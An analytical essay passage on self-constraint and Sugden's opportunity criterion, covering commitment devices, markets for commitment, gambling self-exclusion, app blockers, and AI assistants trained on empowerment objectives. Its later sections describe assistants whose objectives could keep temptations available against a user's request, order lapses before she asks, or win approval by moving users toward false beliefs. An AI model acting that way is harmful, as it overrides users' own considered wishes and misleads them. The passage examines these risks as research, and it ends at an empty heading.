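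Sugden proposed a better test, which is to count how many people use options explicitly meant for self-constraint. He mentioned a British betting firm whose online customers could press a "panic button" to lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. The firm had 2.7 million online users, and the button locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or one in 900. At that rate the total would reach 156,000 in a year, or nearly 6% of users if nobody did it twice. Many users may bet only occasionally and have no need to lock themselves out, so the share among regular gamblers could be higher.

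Take-up is a poor measure of the wish to be bound, however. In a master's thesis, *A Critique on Sugden's Use of Self-Control*, Lever (2021) points out that it misses people who do nothing about their self-control problems and people who try willpower and fail. It also misses those who already have their own device, and those who want to be bound but can't afford to risk a penalty. Errors can also inflate take-up, as with the gym members who signed up both to go more and to go less. With those reservations, take-up averaged 37% for the contracts with penalties that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, and 45% of Toussaert's subjects ranked having no access to the tempting story first.

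Cases in which people want to be bound are probably rare as a share of choices, since a person makes many choices in a week and may want to be bound in only one or two of them. But they are not rare as a share of people, at least if even half of those who accepted commitments in the experiments actually wanted them. The share of people matters more, because Sugden's argument needs people's agreement. In his answer to the critics of his 2018 book, he conceded that the book had relatively little to say about self-control problems that people acknowledge, beyond "a perhaps too casual scepticism" about how common they are.

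### Critics of the responsible agent

That concession came in reply to Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, who argued that people value a sense of agency as well as opportunities. By agency they mean feeling competent and in control of what one does. Sugden adapted their example of a small German town. Each resident might wish to stay away from a new hypermarket because she fears what it will do to her tastes, but find its range and low prices impossible to resist.

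Sugden's general answer is that agency, like health, is good for people, and a person can take it into account when she chooses from her menu, for instance by picking an interesting job over a better-paid one. He doesn't think a theory of public rules needs to advise her on either. This answer works when she can get more agency by choosing it, but not for the residents who can't resist the hypermarket. Sugden recognises self-control as a possible exception.

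He adds that he is writing for people as market participants, not as voters. Townspeople might vote to protect their traditional shops and then shop at the hypermarket themselves, and he doesn't claim that either preference has more authority. The wish to be bound still falls within his subject, because the Filipino savers who opened locked accounts and the Kenyan farmers who turned down a higher price to get monthly payments expressed it as customers and sellers.

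Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, argues that self-constraint is "far from exceptional" and asks why economists should side with the self who acts over the self who plans. The second point is stronger, because Fumagalli gives no figures for how common self-constraint is. Sugden's best defence is that plans are unstable too. What people think matters in life changes with what they are attending to, so there is no special reason to treat an earlier plan as the person's real view.

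That may be a good reason not to rank her wishes on Monday above her wishes on Tuesday, but it doesn't explain why her wishes on Monday should count except when she wants to bind herself. The responsible agent is supposed to identify with her past actions as well as her future ones. If she signs for a locked account on Monday, the signature is as much her own act as her demand for the money on Tuesday. Sugden agrees with Schubert that this ideal has something of the spirit of Disraeli's maxim about never complaining and never explaining, and someone with that attitude would not complain that the account she chose is locked. So the ideal of the responsible agent doesn't by itself show that the option to bind oneself is worthless. That result comes from the formal rule for comparing menus.

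Sugden recognises a self-control problem when a person acts against a preference that she endorses in a calmer state. In *Nudge*, the 2008 book by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, Thaler takes a bowl of cashew nuts away from his dinner guests, who are spoiling their appetites, and they thank him at once. Sugden accepts that they wanted him to do it. Lever also objects that treating such cases as self-control problems gives a person's calmer preferences a higher standing, which the responsible agent is not supposed to do. She argues that Sugden can accept this inconsistency only if such cases are rare.

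Douglas Bernheim, who with Antonio Rangel would discount choices that people make when they misunderstand their options, suggested that much of the economics of mistaken choices could be rewritten as advice to citizens instead of governments. Sugden agrees up to a point, but says citizens must first accept that they make the mistake. Most people will admit that they don't read the small print in insurance contracts, so they may welcome a regulator that makes firms highlight the important clauses. Car buyers may not believe that they neglect fuel costs, and if they don't, an argument for fuel-economy rules based on that mistake won't persuade them. A person who asks for a locked account has already admitted her problem, so even on Sugden's terms there can be an argument for helping her.

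Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, call the opportunity criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. They draw on the self-determination theory of the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, which emphasises people's need to feel autonomous and competent. Sugden (2024), in *Self-realisation and Usefulness*, had already criticised this theory for overlooking the satisfaction people get from being useful to one another, including through trade. The dispute is partly about what a good life contains, which the criterion was supposed to let each citizen decide. The objection from self-constraint is harder for Sugden to dismiss because it relies only on what some citizens say they want.

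### Three ways to repair the criterion

**Exempting self-control cases.** The smallest change would be to keep the criterion but not apply it to preferences that a person disavows. In a note to his 2005 paper, Sugden suggests this might be done by treating a disavowed impulse as if it belonged to another player in a game. In the treat example, the other player will eat the treat on Tuesday if it is there. For the person choosing on Monday, the longer menu is therefore only as good as eating the treat, so the block is worth having. The criterion would still apply to Joe's lottery ticket, since he disavows nothing.

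It is hard to decide which preferences she has disavowed, because on Monday she may disown the appetite she will have on Tuesday, then on Tuesday disown the scruples she had on Monday. Giving priority to her calmer judgement brings back the dispute about the long-run criterion, which Sugden had hoped to avoid. It also gives the wrong answer for someone who plans badly, such as the person who expects a pleasure of 6 from a treat that is worth 9 to her.

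**Counting the power to bind oneself as an opportunity.** The criterion is supposed to value a person's being able to do what she wants when she wants it. She may want to sign up for a block on Monday, and the criterion could value her being able to do that too. But it can't simply count the power to bind herself alongside her other powers. Suppose one bank offers only ordinary accounts, another also offers a locked account, and a third offers both but lets the customer open the locked account whenever she asks. Customers of the third bank have every power that customers of the second have, plus the power to change their minds. Adding up powers would therefore rank the third bank first, although its lock doesn't bind anyone.

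The criterion can give the second bank's account value only if it allows that being unable to undo a choice can be in a person's interest. That means giving up the rule that a shorter menu is never better, at least when the person has chosen the shorter menu herself. Time limits, like those on Dutch self-binding statements, would protect people whose views change. Changing the criterion in this way would not help naive people, who will never ask to be bound.

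Fumagalli describes self-constraint as giving up short-term options to gain long-term ones, which suggests comparing the lives a person can lead instead of the menus she faces at each moment. If the woman with 180 to spend over two years keeps all her money in the bank, she could divide it in any way, but she will spend 120 in the first year and 60 in the second. If she can also buy a house that is slow to sell, she has a second life she can actually lead, with 90 to spend in each year.

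Lever's thesis similarly argues that the wide availability of unhealthy food can reduce people's effective freedom to keep the weight they want, and that governments may restrict some options when many people share the problem.

The drawback of this repair is that it makes opportunity depend on willpower. Two people with the same money and shops would have different opportunities if one gave in to temptation more easily, and a government assessing those opportunities would have to predict how each would behave. Sugden defined opportunities independently of people's preferences partly to avoid such judgements. Ranking lives also doesn't help the diner who always resists the cake, unless the effort of resisting counts as making her life different.

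| | Sugden's rule | Exempt self-control cases | Count the power to bind oneself | Rank whole lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can have a block on the treat, and wants it | no gain | gain | gain | gain |
| Someone imposes a block she didn't ask for | loss | gain, if she disavows the craving | loss | one life replaces another |
| What a government must know about her | nothing | which preferences she disavows | what she has asked for | how she will behave |

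Counting the power to bind oneself as an opportunity seems the best of the three options for a criterion that citizens are meant to agree on. It gives people who want to be bound a reason to accept the criterion, takes nothing from those who don't, and lets a government apply it without judging anyone's character. The case for ordinary markets stays largely intact, because few purchases involve a request to be bound. A cigarette tax or a compulsory pension would still count as a loss of opportunity for people who hadn't asked for it, and a government would have to justify it on other grounds, such as their health or the result of a vote.

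## The option to bind oneself as something markets supply

If some people want to be bound and others don't, one compromise is to let firms sell commitment. The diner could buy cake or pay somebody to keep it from her, and no government would have to decide which of her wishes counts. So far firms sell few such products. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson looks for examples that behavioural economists didn't invent and finds little beyond website blockers and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand.

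### Trading with one's later self

Sugden's main argument that markets serve people with changing preferences comes from a model he built with Ben McQuillin. *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2012) describes a "storage economy", in which people start with stocks of goods and choose when to consume them. The paper concludes that competitive markets give people with changing preferences as much opportunity as possible, by letting a person's earlier and later selves trade with each other.

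In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, Sugden gives an example in which everyone is alike and starts with one unit of wine and one unit of money, which stands for all other goods. Each person can consume them in either of two periods. In the first period he gives money three times as much weight as wine, and he plans his second-period consumption using the same weights. But when the second period comes, he gives wine three times as much weight as money.

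Without traders, everyone wants to swap wine for money in the first period, so the price of wine falls to a third of a unit of money, at which people are content to keep what they have. In the second period everyone wants more wine, so the price rises to 3 units.

If the market also includes traders who care only about profit and can predict the change, they buy wine early and sell it late, and competition between them brings the price to 1 in both periods. Each person sells half a unit of wine in the first period and buys it back in the second.

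| | Money, period 1 | Wine, period 1 | Money, period 2 | Wine, period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without traders | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With traders | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The traders end up with no profit, and their trades amount to an exchange between each person and his later self. Sugden compares them to a seaside café owner who sees a good weather forecast on Friday and buys extra crab for Saturday's customers, some of whom still plan to spend the day weeding.

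In general, nobody can complain of having missed a trade that others would have accepted. Suppose a man says he wanted some other combination of goods. If it was worth no more at market prices than what he started with, he could have had it. If it was worth more, someone else would have had to accept less than the market price, and had no reason to. Sugden explains in *Disengaging liberalism from rationality* that the only assumption this needs about what people want is that they never choose a trade that leaves them with less money than another they could make. Their preferences needn't be consistent from one period to the next.

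But the man in the wine example might wish the traders had stayed away. By the weights he plans with, the consumption in the second row is only as good as having 0.43 of each good in each period, compared with 0.5 without traders. He would do best if the traders bought his wine in the first period and then refused to sell him any in the second. He could then carry out his plan of 0.75 money and 0.25 wine in both periods, which by the same weights is as good as 0.57 of each good.

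Sugden's model treats each self as responsible only for decisions in its own period, so the earlier self has no authority to close off the later one's trades. The result therefore supports markets for someone who wants to act on each preference as it comes, but it can't show that they also serve someone who wants to be held to a plan, because the model leaves out the binding commitment he wants to buy.

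### Locks and keys

As Sugden acknowledges, a market that sells constraints will also sell "counter-technologies" for escaping them. A trader who keeps a promise not to sell the man wine loses a sale, and the man can still buy wine from traders who made no such promise.

*On the feasibility of market solutions to self-control problems* (Köszegi, 2005) studies whether competing firms can supply this kind of commitment. Suppose a treat costs 1 to make and does harm worth 8 the next day, which a buyer with a β of 0.5 counts as 4. At a price of 1 she buys whenever the pleasure is above 5, although by the long-run criterion she should buy only when it is above 9. On Monday, a firm could offer to charge her 5 per treat and refund the expected extra in advance. If she could buy only from that firm, she would make the right choice. But on Tuesday she can buy the treat for 1 at any other shop, so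 no firm can afford to offer the refund. For cigarettes, Köszegi calculates that the price would have to rise by about $3 to $12 a pack to correct smokers' choices, which would make it easy for rivals to undercut.

Contracts for things that are good for people can survive competition. Suppose a gym visit costs the gym 5 to provide and gives the member a later benefit worth 8, which she counts as only 4 when deciding whether to go. If the gym charges a fee in advance and then 1 per visit, she goes whenever the unpleasantness of the visit is below 3, which is the right choice by the long-run criterion. Other gyms can't tempt her away, because they would lose money by charging less than 1 per visit. Even naive members get this kind of contract, since they overestimate how often they will go and so are willing to pay a large fee in advance.

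Competition can make things worse when the product is harmful. Köszegi notes that a seller with market power charges more, which offsets some of the buyer's lack of self-control.

Excluding other shops doesn't solve the problem if the buyer misjudges her self-control even slightly. In the earlier example, the treat costs nothing and gives a pleasure of 6. One firm offers a free block that it will never lift. A rival offers a block that it will lift for 1.90, and pays her nearly 1.90 to sign. If she believes her β is 0.6, she expects to value the treat at only 1.2 on Tuesday, so she expects to keep the rival's payment and skip the treat. On Tuesday the treat is worth 2 to her, so she pays the fee and eats the treat. She ends up where she would have been with no block. If she believed her β was 0.51, a fee of 1.95 would have the same effect. Köszegi concludes more generally that even the slightest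 naivety can keep such a market from giving buyers any self-control, and that only a government can change the price at every shop.

### Gambling and the duty to refuse

Self-exclusion, in which a gambler asks to be barred from betting, binds her only if every bookmaker takes part. A customer who pressed the British betting firm's panic button could still bet somewhere else a few minutes later. Each bookmaker would gain by not checking a shared register and turning her away, so the law has to require them all to do it. She would remain free to ask for a bet, but a firm that took it would be breaking the rules.

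Such a register covers only firms that a regulator can punish, which leaves out unlicensed foreign sites. People whom every licensed firm refuses can still turn to these sites, and some determined gamblers could end up betting with less scrupulous firms than before. Others will lose the craving before they find such a site, so the register can help them despite this gap.

*Alienable (not Inalienable) Right to Buy*, a post on an internet forum, would extend the idea to shopping in general by letting people give up their right to buy certain things. A seller might even have to show that a chocolate buyer's "long-term self" was in charge of the purchase. According to the post, this may not work at first. Requiring such evidence for every sale would also burden people who never asked to be bound, whereas a register would not.

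### Blocking one's own phone

Software makes self-control tools cheap, and there are hundreds of them. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) cites a review by Ulrik Lyngs and others of 367 such tools. About 60% of the tools in Google's app store blocked apps, and about half of those for Chrome hid distracting features, such as Facebook's newsfeed.

The tools differ in how easily users can get out of them. Apple's Screen Time lets a user press "Ignore Limit" when her time is up, while the desktop program Freedom blocks websites with no override. Stricter tools generally cut screen time more, but they also frustrate people, who then stop using them. In one study that Lukoff and colleagues describe, users started with difficult restrictions and drifted to easier ones, though they still hoped to go back. A firm that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to let them override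 their limits.

A time limit also misses much of what people want. Lukoff and colleagues asked 606 American YouTube users what they would change about their viewing. Only 37% of the goals they named were to watch less, while 51% were to watch more of some kinds of video or less of others.

The researchers then built an app for watching YouTube videos and tested three versions of it on 46 people who wanted to change their habits. Explore opened with popular recommendations, played the next video automatically and added the word "viral" to every search. Focus opened with a search box and had no automatic play or related videos. Switch let people move between the two whenever they liked. Each person used each version for a week, then rated it from 1 to 7. The table shows medians.

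| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the app that week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

People rated Switch higher than Explore on all three measures, but clearly higher than Focus only on satisfaction. They typically switched eight or nine times in the week. Many searched for something in Focus, watched it, and only then turned on the recommendations.

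Switch isn't strictly a commitment device, since people can leave Focus without penalty, and Lukoff and colleagues acknowledge the paradox. They think it worked by keeping distractions out of sight when people arrived with something in mind. That would also reduce the effort of resisting, which matters in Gul and Pesendorfer's model even for people who never give in. The ratings are weaker evidence that Switch can stop people who want to be stopped. Everyone tried Switch last, and the word "viral" spoiled the searches in Explore. The researchers also didn't measure time spent on YouTube itself, which anyone could still open.

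YouTube controls the recommendations in its own app, so a built-in Focus mode would need the company's cooperation. Lukoff and colleagues suggest reassuring such companies that Focus didn't reduce viewing time, though that result would not appeal to people who hoped to watch less.

### Restrictions that nobody asks for

People spend much of their lives under restrictions that help them keep to their plans, but they seldom buy these restrictions separately. Laibson uses the term "private paternalism" for private organisations advancing a person's interests by restricting her freedom. Colleges impose deadlines, attendance rules and laptop bans, but they advertise climbing walls and juice bars. Employers require fixed hours and progress reports, but they don't use these restrictions to attract workers.

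Laibson draws on the economic historian Gregory Clark, who argued in 1994 that workers in the Industrial Revolution "effectively hired the capitalists to discipline and coerce them". This is a generous reading of factory life. Richard Ely, the economist Laibson's lecture is named after, was much more critical of nineteenth-century factories.

Laibson uses a simple model of work to explain why employers would supply discipline that nobody requests. Effort e lowers a worker's utility by e²/2 today and raises it by e tomorrow. By the long-run criterion the best effort is 1, which leaves her 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 better off. If her β is 0.5 and nobody supervises her, she chooses an effort of 0.5 and is only 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375 better off. A naive applicant expects to choose an effort of 1 wherever she works, so she sees no benefit in a firm's deadlines and supervisors. If she instead compares firms by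 how well their past workers have done, she will choose the strict one, so firms gain by imposing discipline even though they don't gain by advertising it.

This depends on applicants judging by other people's results rather than by their own forecasts. Laibson warns that employers can exploit naive people who rely on their forecasts. The mechanism also needs an organisation that can watch what people do. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* concludes that it works less well in households, where there may be nobody present, able or willing to enforce the rules. Most eating, drinking and gambling takes place outside work, and a customer can't easily find out how a casino's regulars are doing ten years later.

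Some sellers earn more when customers lapse. The Mexican pawnshops made more from borrowers who defaulted than from those who repaid, and Köszegi points to casinos that offer free alcohol. Others sell products that seem to help buyers restrain themselves. In a thesis on the package sizes of tempting foods, Christensen argues that a small packet may serve to exploit naive buyers and that the large one may be the real commitment device. A shopper can buy a small bag of crisps intending to eat little, then go back for another that evening.

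### Ways out

A commitment product with no exit can trap someone who has changed her mind for good reasons or faces an emergency, but one she can leave whenever she likes is useless as a commitment. The terms of release therefore matter as much as the restriction.

**Cooling-off delays.** Suppose a block on daily treats stays in place until the day after she asks to remove it. With the pleasure at 6, the harm at 8 and a β of 0.5, she wants a treat today, but her request can affect only tomorrow's, which she still plans to refuse, so she doesn't ask. If her pleasure from treats has risen to 9, she values tomorrow's at 0.5 × (9 − 8) = 0.5 and does ask. A one-day delay is therefore enough to distinguish a lasting change of mind from a passing appetite. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested phone limits with the same delay, which people could loosen only from the next day.

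A delay prevents quick access in an emergency. It also fails when the craving lasts longer than the delay, as a manic episode would with a week's notice. A naive person may ask for release to keep her options open, confident that she won't use it.

A lock that ends on a fixed date limits how long an old plan can bind someone whose goals have changed. But it also stops protecting her on that date, even if she still needs it. She can renew it, but she won't if she has to decide just as the lock ends and the temptation is in front of her. She is more likely to renew if she has to decide a week earlier. An expiry date also doesn't help in an emergency that comes before the lock ends.

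A third party can release someone from a commitment for reasons that a fixed date or delay can't take into account. The Philippine bank would open its locked accounts early for a hospital stay, and a Dutch judge decides whether the circumstances described in a self-binding statement have arisen. It is important that the bound person doesn't make this decision. With the emergency account that Beshears and colleagues tested, savers decided for themselves and could open the account by typing any sentence.

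The bound person loses some privacy because she has to explain herself, and she may have to wait, as Dutch patients do. She also gives someone power over her. A friend may give in to pleading or refuse out of spite, and a firm that charges for release profits from her weakness. Whoever can release her should therefore gain nothing by doing so. A delay could be added, so that she can release herself by waiting and needs permission only when she can't wait.

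## AI assistants that widen what their users can do

Most tools that hold people to a limit do only one job, such as blocking a website. An AI assistant that shops, makes bookings and answers questions could hold its user to many kinds of limits or help her get around them, depending partly on how its developers train it. Some researchers propose training assistants with an empowerment objective, which rewards them for increasing a person's ability to reach many different outcomes. This objective assumes that more options are better, so it is poorly suited to someone who asks for fewer.

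### Rewarding influence over what happens

An assistant may struggle to infer what its user wants from her behaviour because people act inconsistently, change their minds and don't always know their own goals. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead reward the assistant when the user's actions have more influence over the future, whatever she is trying to do.

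The measure comes from information theory. Suppose a diner is equally likely to order any of four dishes, and the kitchen brings what she orders. Her order settles which of four outcomes happens, which counts as 2 bits of influence (log₂ 4). If the kitchen sends out dishes at random, her order counts as 0 bits. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced this measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. They based it on the most influential way of acting open to an agent. Myers and colleagues base theirs on how the user actually behaves:

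E = average of [ I(a₀; s⁺) + γ I(a₁; s⁺) + γ² I(a₂; s⁺) + … ]

a₀, a₁ and so on are the user's actions at each step, and s⁺ is the state of the world at some later moment. I is the number of bits that an action reveals about that later state, given the situation in which she acts. γ, which is below 1, gives less weight to later steps.

In simulations, an assistant trained this way learned to move obstacles out of a player's path and to pass ingredients to a simulated cook that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen the pair scored 91, compared with 69 for a helper that moved at random and 39 for one that tried to infer the cook's goals. Myers and colleagues did not test the assistant with real people.

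Myers and colleagues also prove that more influence over the long run guarantees a user a higher minimum for how well she does on average across her possible goals. The proof assumes that those goals are spread evenly over everything that could happen and that she can eventually reach any state. Because the guarantee is for an average over all goals, it offers little to someone whose goal is to have fewer options. They see this as perhaps the main risk of their approach. For example, having a child leaves a couple with far fewer holidays to choose from, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason.

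The formula also gives odd results for a tempted person. Suppose a woman can eat a treat or refuse it each day. If she always refuses, an observer can predict her choice, and she scores 0 bits. If she gives in on one day in ten she scores 0.47, and if she gives in on half the days she scores 1, the maximum. Blocking the treat would return her score to 0. An assistant trained on this measure would therefore be rewarded for keeping the treat available, and rewarded most when the user gave in half the time.

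### A coding assistant that stops at the decision

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. These assistants often suggest a long block that starts well and then solves the wrong problem. When the next lines are predictable, writing them gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant can write them for her. It should stop where she has a real decision to make.

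Their training method, Empower, needs no feedback from users. It cuts a finished program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how probable the text after the cut is. The assistant learns to suggest the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold, which was 1/16 in their study with people. At that threshold, if the next line has a probability of 1/2, the next two together 1/10, and the next three 1/40, the assistant learns to write two lines and stop. The programs in the training data were a language model's attempts at 4,138 competition problems.

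Eighteen people then each worked on one of two programming problems, alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. One assistant had been trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to short suggestions. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which was which.

Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more than the other assistant. Empower made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Eleven found Empower's suggestions more relevant, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

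These figures imply that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the Empower assistant and 21 from the other, so they preferred the assistant that did less for them. This is good evidence that programmers dislike interruptions, but weaker evidence that the Empower assistant gave them more influence over the program.

Ellis and colleagues suggest extending the method to assistants that predict when a person would take an action and take it for her. That would help with routine code, but a present-biased person may be most predictable when she lapses. If she plans every Monday to refuse a treat and orders it every Tuesday, the assistant would learn to order it before she asks.

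### Counting the goals a person can reach

Influence over the future differs from the ability to get what one wants, and measures of influence usually ignore the mistakes people make. Heitzig and Potham therefore measure a person's ability to achieve goals in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They have worked out their proposal in small invented situations but have not yet tested it.

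In their framework, a goal is any condition of the world that someone might want. The assistant doesn't guess which goals a user has, but it needs a model of how she would behave if she had each one, mistakes included. From this it calculates her capability C for each goal, which is the probability that she attains it, reduced by a constant factor for every step she has to wait. Her power I adds up these capabilities over all the goals she might have:

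I = log₂ [ C(g₁)^ζ + C(g₂)^ζ + C(g₃)^ζ + … ]

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so one outcome a user can be sure of attaining counts for more than two that she attains half the time. Heitzig and Potham favour a ζ of 2. With that value, a diner who can be sure of getting whichever of four dishes she wants has a power of 2 bits. If she gets the dish she wants only half the time, each dish counts for a quarter, the four add up to 1, and her power is 0.

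When an assistant affects several people, the formula gives most weight to those with the least power:

P = −log₂ [ 2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + … ]

Suppose ξ (xi) is 1 and two people each have a choice between two things, so each has 1 bit of power. If one of them loses that choice, nothing the assistant does for the other can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham's assistant would usually choose actions that keep P high over time, giving extra weight to periods and outcomes in which people have little power.

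Because the measure allows for mistakes, a longer menu can reduce a person's power. Suppose an assistant offers k options, each of which fulfils a different goal, and that the user picks the one she wants with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

This β measures how reliably people choose and has nothing to do with the β of present bias. At 0 she picks at random, and at higher values she makes fewer mistakes. Her power is then log₂ of k times this probability raised to the power ζ, and it is greatest when

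k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

If β and ζ are both 2, the best menu has about six options.

| Options offered | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Her power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 24 | 24% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 |

The smaller display in the jam experiment also had six options, but that is a coincidence. The best menu has 19 options when β is 3.

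The rule corrects for slips but not for temptation. Someone who slips is equally likely to end up with any of the unwanted options, so only the number of options matters. Under this rule, adding chocolate cake to a menu does no more harm than adding another soup, even though the diner wants to avoid the cake.

### A user who asks to be blocked

Heitzig and Potham do not work out a case in which a user asks for fewer options, so what follows is an inference from their formula. The formula can account for temptation if its model of the user's behaviour does. Suppose a woman always succeeds when her goal is to eat a treat, but only one time in ten when her goal is to refuse it. With ζ at 2, the sum is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01, and her power is just above 0 bits. If the assistant removes the treat, she can't eat it and is certain to go without, so the sum is 1 and her power is exactly 0. Leaving the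 treat there therefore scores slightly higher, however small her chance of refusing and however clearly she asks for the block.

The result changes when a temptation gets in the way of several goals. Suppose a diner might want soup, fish or salad, but when cake is available she ends up with it half the time, whichever of the three she meant to order. With cake on the menu the sum is 3 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.75, and without it the sum is 3. The assistant would leave out the cake, even if she had never asked it to. In both examples, its choice depends on how many goals the temptation spoils, regardless of what the user asks for.

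Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to withhold some harmful options, though they offer this as a hypothesis without formal analysis. If it could give someone the means to harm himself, it would weigh the power he gains now against the power he might lose later, and provide the means only if he would most probably not harm himself. That could protect the former gambler, who can do much less after losing his wages. It would not help a woman whose treat spoils Wednesday but leaves her able to do everything she could do before, because the assistant doesn't count regret or the effort of resisting.

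A request for a block is also an instruction. This assistant has a reason to follow instructions, since doing so helps people attain their goals, but it also has a reason to check them first. Suppose a user wants either A or B, gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and loses 1% of the value with each step of delay. If the assistant obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again when she doesn't, the chance rises to 0.96. Asking for a second confirmation lowers it slightly.

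Heitzig and Potham add that the assistant should hesitate more before doing something irreversible, because waiting leaves the user in control for longer. This caution can defeat the purpose of a lock. If the assistant asks the user to confirm the lock when the treat is already in front of her, she will say no. The formula would also tend to favour a lock that she can open whenever she asks, because it keeps all her options open, but such a lock doesn't bind her.

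They also suggest a middle course, in which the assistant gradually learns which goals a user is likely to have and weights the sum accordingly. In the treat example, the block scores higher once the assistant puts the probability that she wants to refuse slightly above one half. Her request on Monday is evidence that she wants to refuse, but her request for the treat on Tuesday is evidence against it. The assistant's decision then depends on how quickly it discards what it learned on Monday, and the developer who sets that speed is also deciding how much the earlier self counts.

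### A limit set on Monday

Suppose a user asks her assistant on Monday to block video apps after 10 p.m. for the rest of the month. At 11 p.m. on Friday, she asks it to lift the block. The assistant could follow her latest request, follow the earlier one, or ask her again in the morning and lift the block from Saturday evening if she still wants that.

The best response depends on why she is asking. In the table, a late evening of videos leaves her 8 worse off the next day. She is present-biased and gives half weight to everything that comes later. The results use the long-run criterion.

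| Why she asks on Friday | Obey at once | Keep the block | Ask again in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A craving: the evening is worth 6 to her | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| A mistake on Monday: the evening is really worth 9 | +1 each evening | 0 | +1 each evening from Saturday |
| An emergency: she needs an app tonight | no loss | possibly a large loss | possibly a large loss |

On a single evening without emergencies, obeying at once does better than keeping the block only if cravings account for less than a third of such requests. Asking again in the morning works in the first two rows, as a cooling-off delay does. The evening is then still some hours away, so she gives it the same half weight as its cost. A confirmation on Friday night would catch little besides accidental requests, since a person with a craving means what she says. If the assistant waited until eleven on Saturday to ask, the craving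 might well have returned.

Some users underestimate their cravings, which is a reason for an assistant not to lift a block as soon as they ask. The assistant could ask how firm the block should be when a user sets it up, but a user who underestimates her cravings will see no need for a firm one. An assistant that is strict only on request would therefore be lenient with many of the people who most need help. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested phone limits that people could loosen only from the next day, and these limits reduced use.

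People sometimes choose commitments badly, which is a reason for an assistant not to enforce a user's limit all month. At the American gym, some members signed up for both a contract to go more and a contract to go less. Users may make such mistakes even more often with a limit that takes ten seconds to set than with a contract that puts money at stake. A short delay before lifting the limit seems the best default for ordinary limits, because a badly chosen one then affects only one evening.

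In an emergency, the assistant could unblock only the apps a user needs. If her sister is in hospital, it can open a messaging app for the night and leave the videos blocked. It would still have to judge whether the emergency is real, and she may learn which excuses it accepts. Other tools rely on effort, such as one Lukoff and colleagues describe that makes people type an arbitrary string of digits before opening a distracting app. This works like a small penalty, so it will stop weak cravings but not strong ones.

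The assistant should also tell the user on Monday what it will do on Friday. Heitzig and Potham prove that an assistant following their objective never does worse by openly committing to what it would do anyway, and usually does better, because the user can then plan around it. Their proof assumes a single, perfectly rational user. The practical case for telling her is stronger if she isn't, because she may otherwise rely on a block that the assistant will lift as soon as she asks.

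### What users approve of

Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, which mostly record what people prefer at the time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined whether such approval is a good guide to what users would endorse later. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude is made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. To protect users' privacy, Claude models classified and summarised the conversations.

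Sharma and colleagues use "empowerment" in a sense that has little to do with the number of options. They define a conversation as disempowering if it moves a person towards false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really hers, or actions that go against her values. Someone who sends an ex-partner a message written by an assistant has lost no options, but she may be disempowered if it isn't what she would have wanted to say. They don't consider deferring to someone else harmful in itself. By this definition, an assistant that held a user to a limit she valued would take away options without disempowering her. But it would have to know which of her wishes expressed her values, and Monday's self and Friday's self disagree about that.

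A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Conversations with a severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common of the severe cases, made up 0.076% of the total. When the researchers included moderate cases and the other kinds of distortion, the share was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% for software development. The summaries of severe cases describe some users who depended heavily on the assistant and kept giving in to the temptation to consult it on everyday decisions after saying that they meant to act independently.

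In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that a user had actually acted against her values. Users who had come to hold false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, perhaps because they hadn't noticed their beliefs were false.

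One would expect this pattern if some users like a response at first and regret it later, but the evidence is indirect. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the higher ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

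They also tested a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often disempowering ones appeared.

An assistant trained on ratings a user gives at eleven on Friday night would learn to lift the block she set, because that is what she wants at the time. Asking her for a rating the next morning would give some weight to the judgement that led her to set it.

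### Gamblers looking for a way round their own ban

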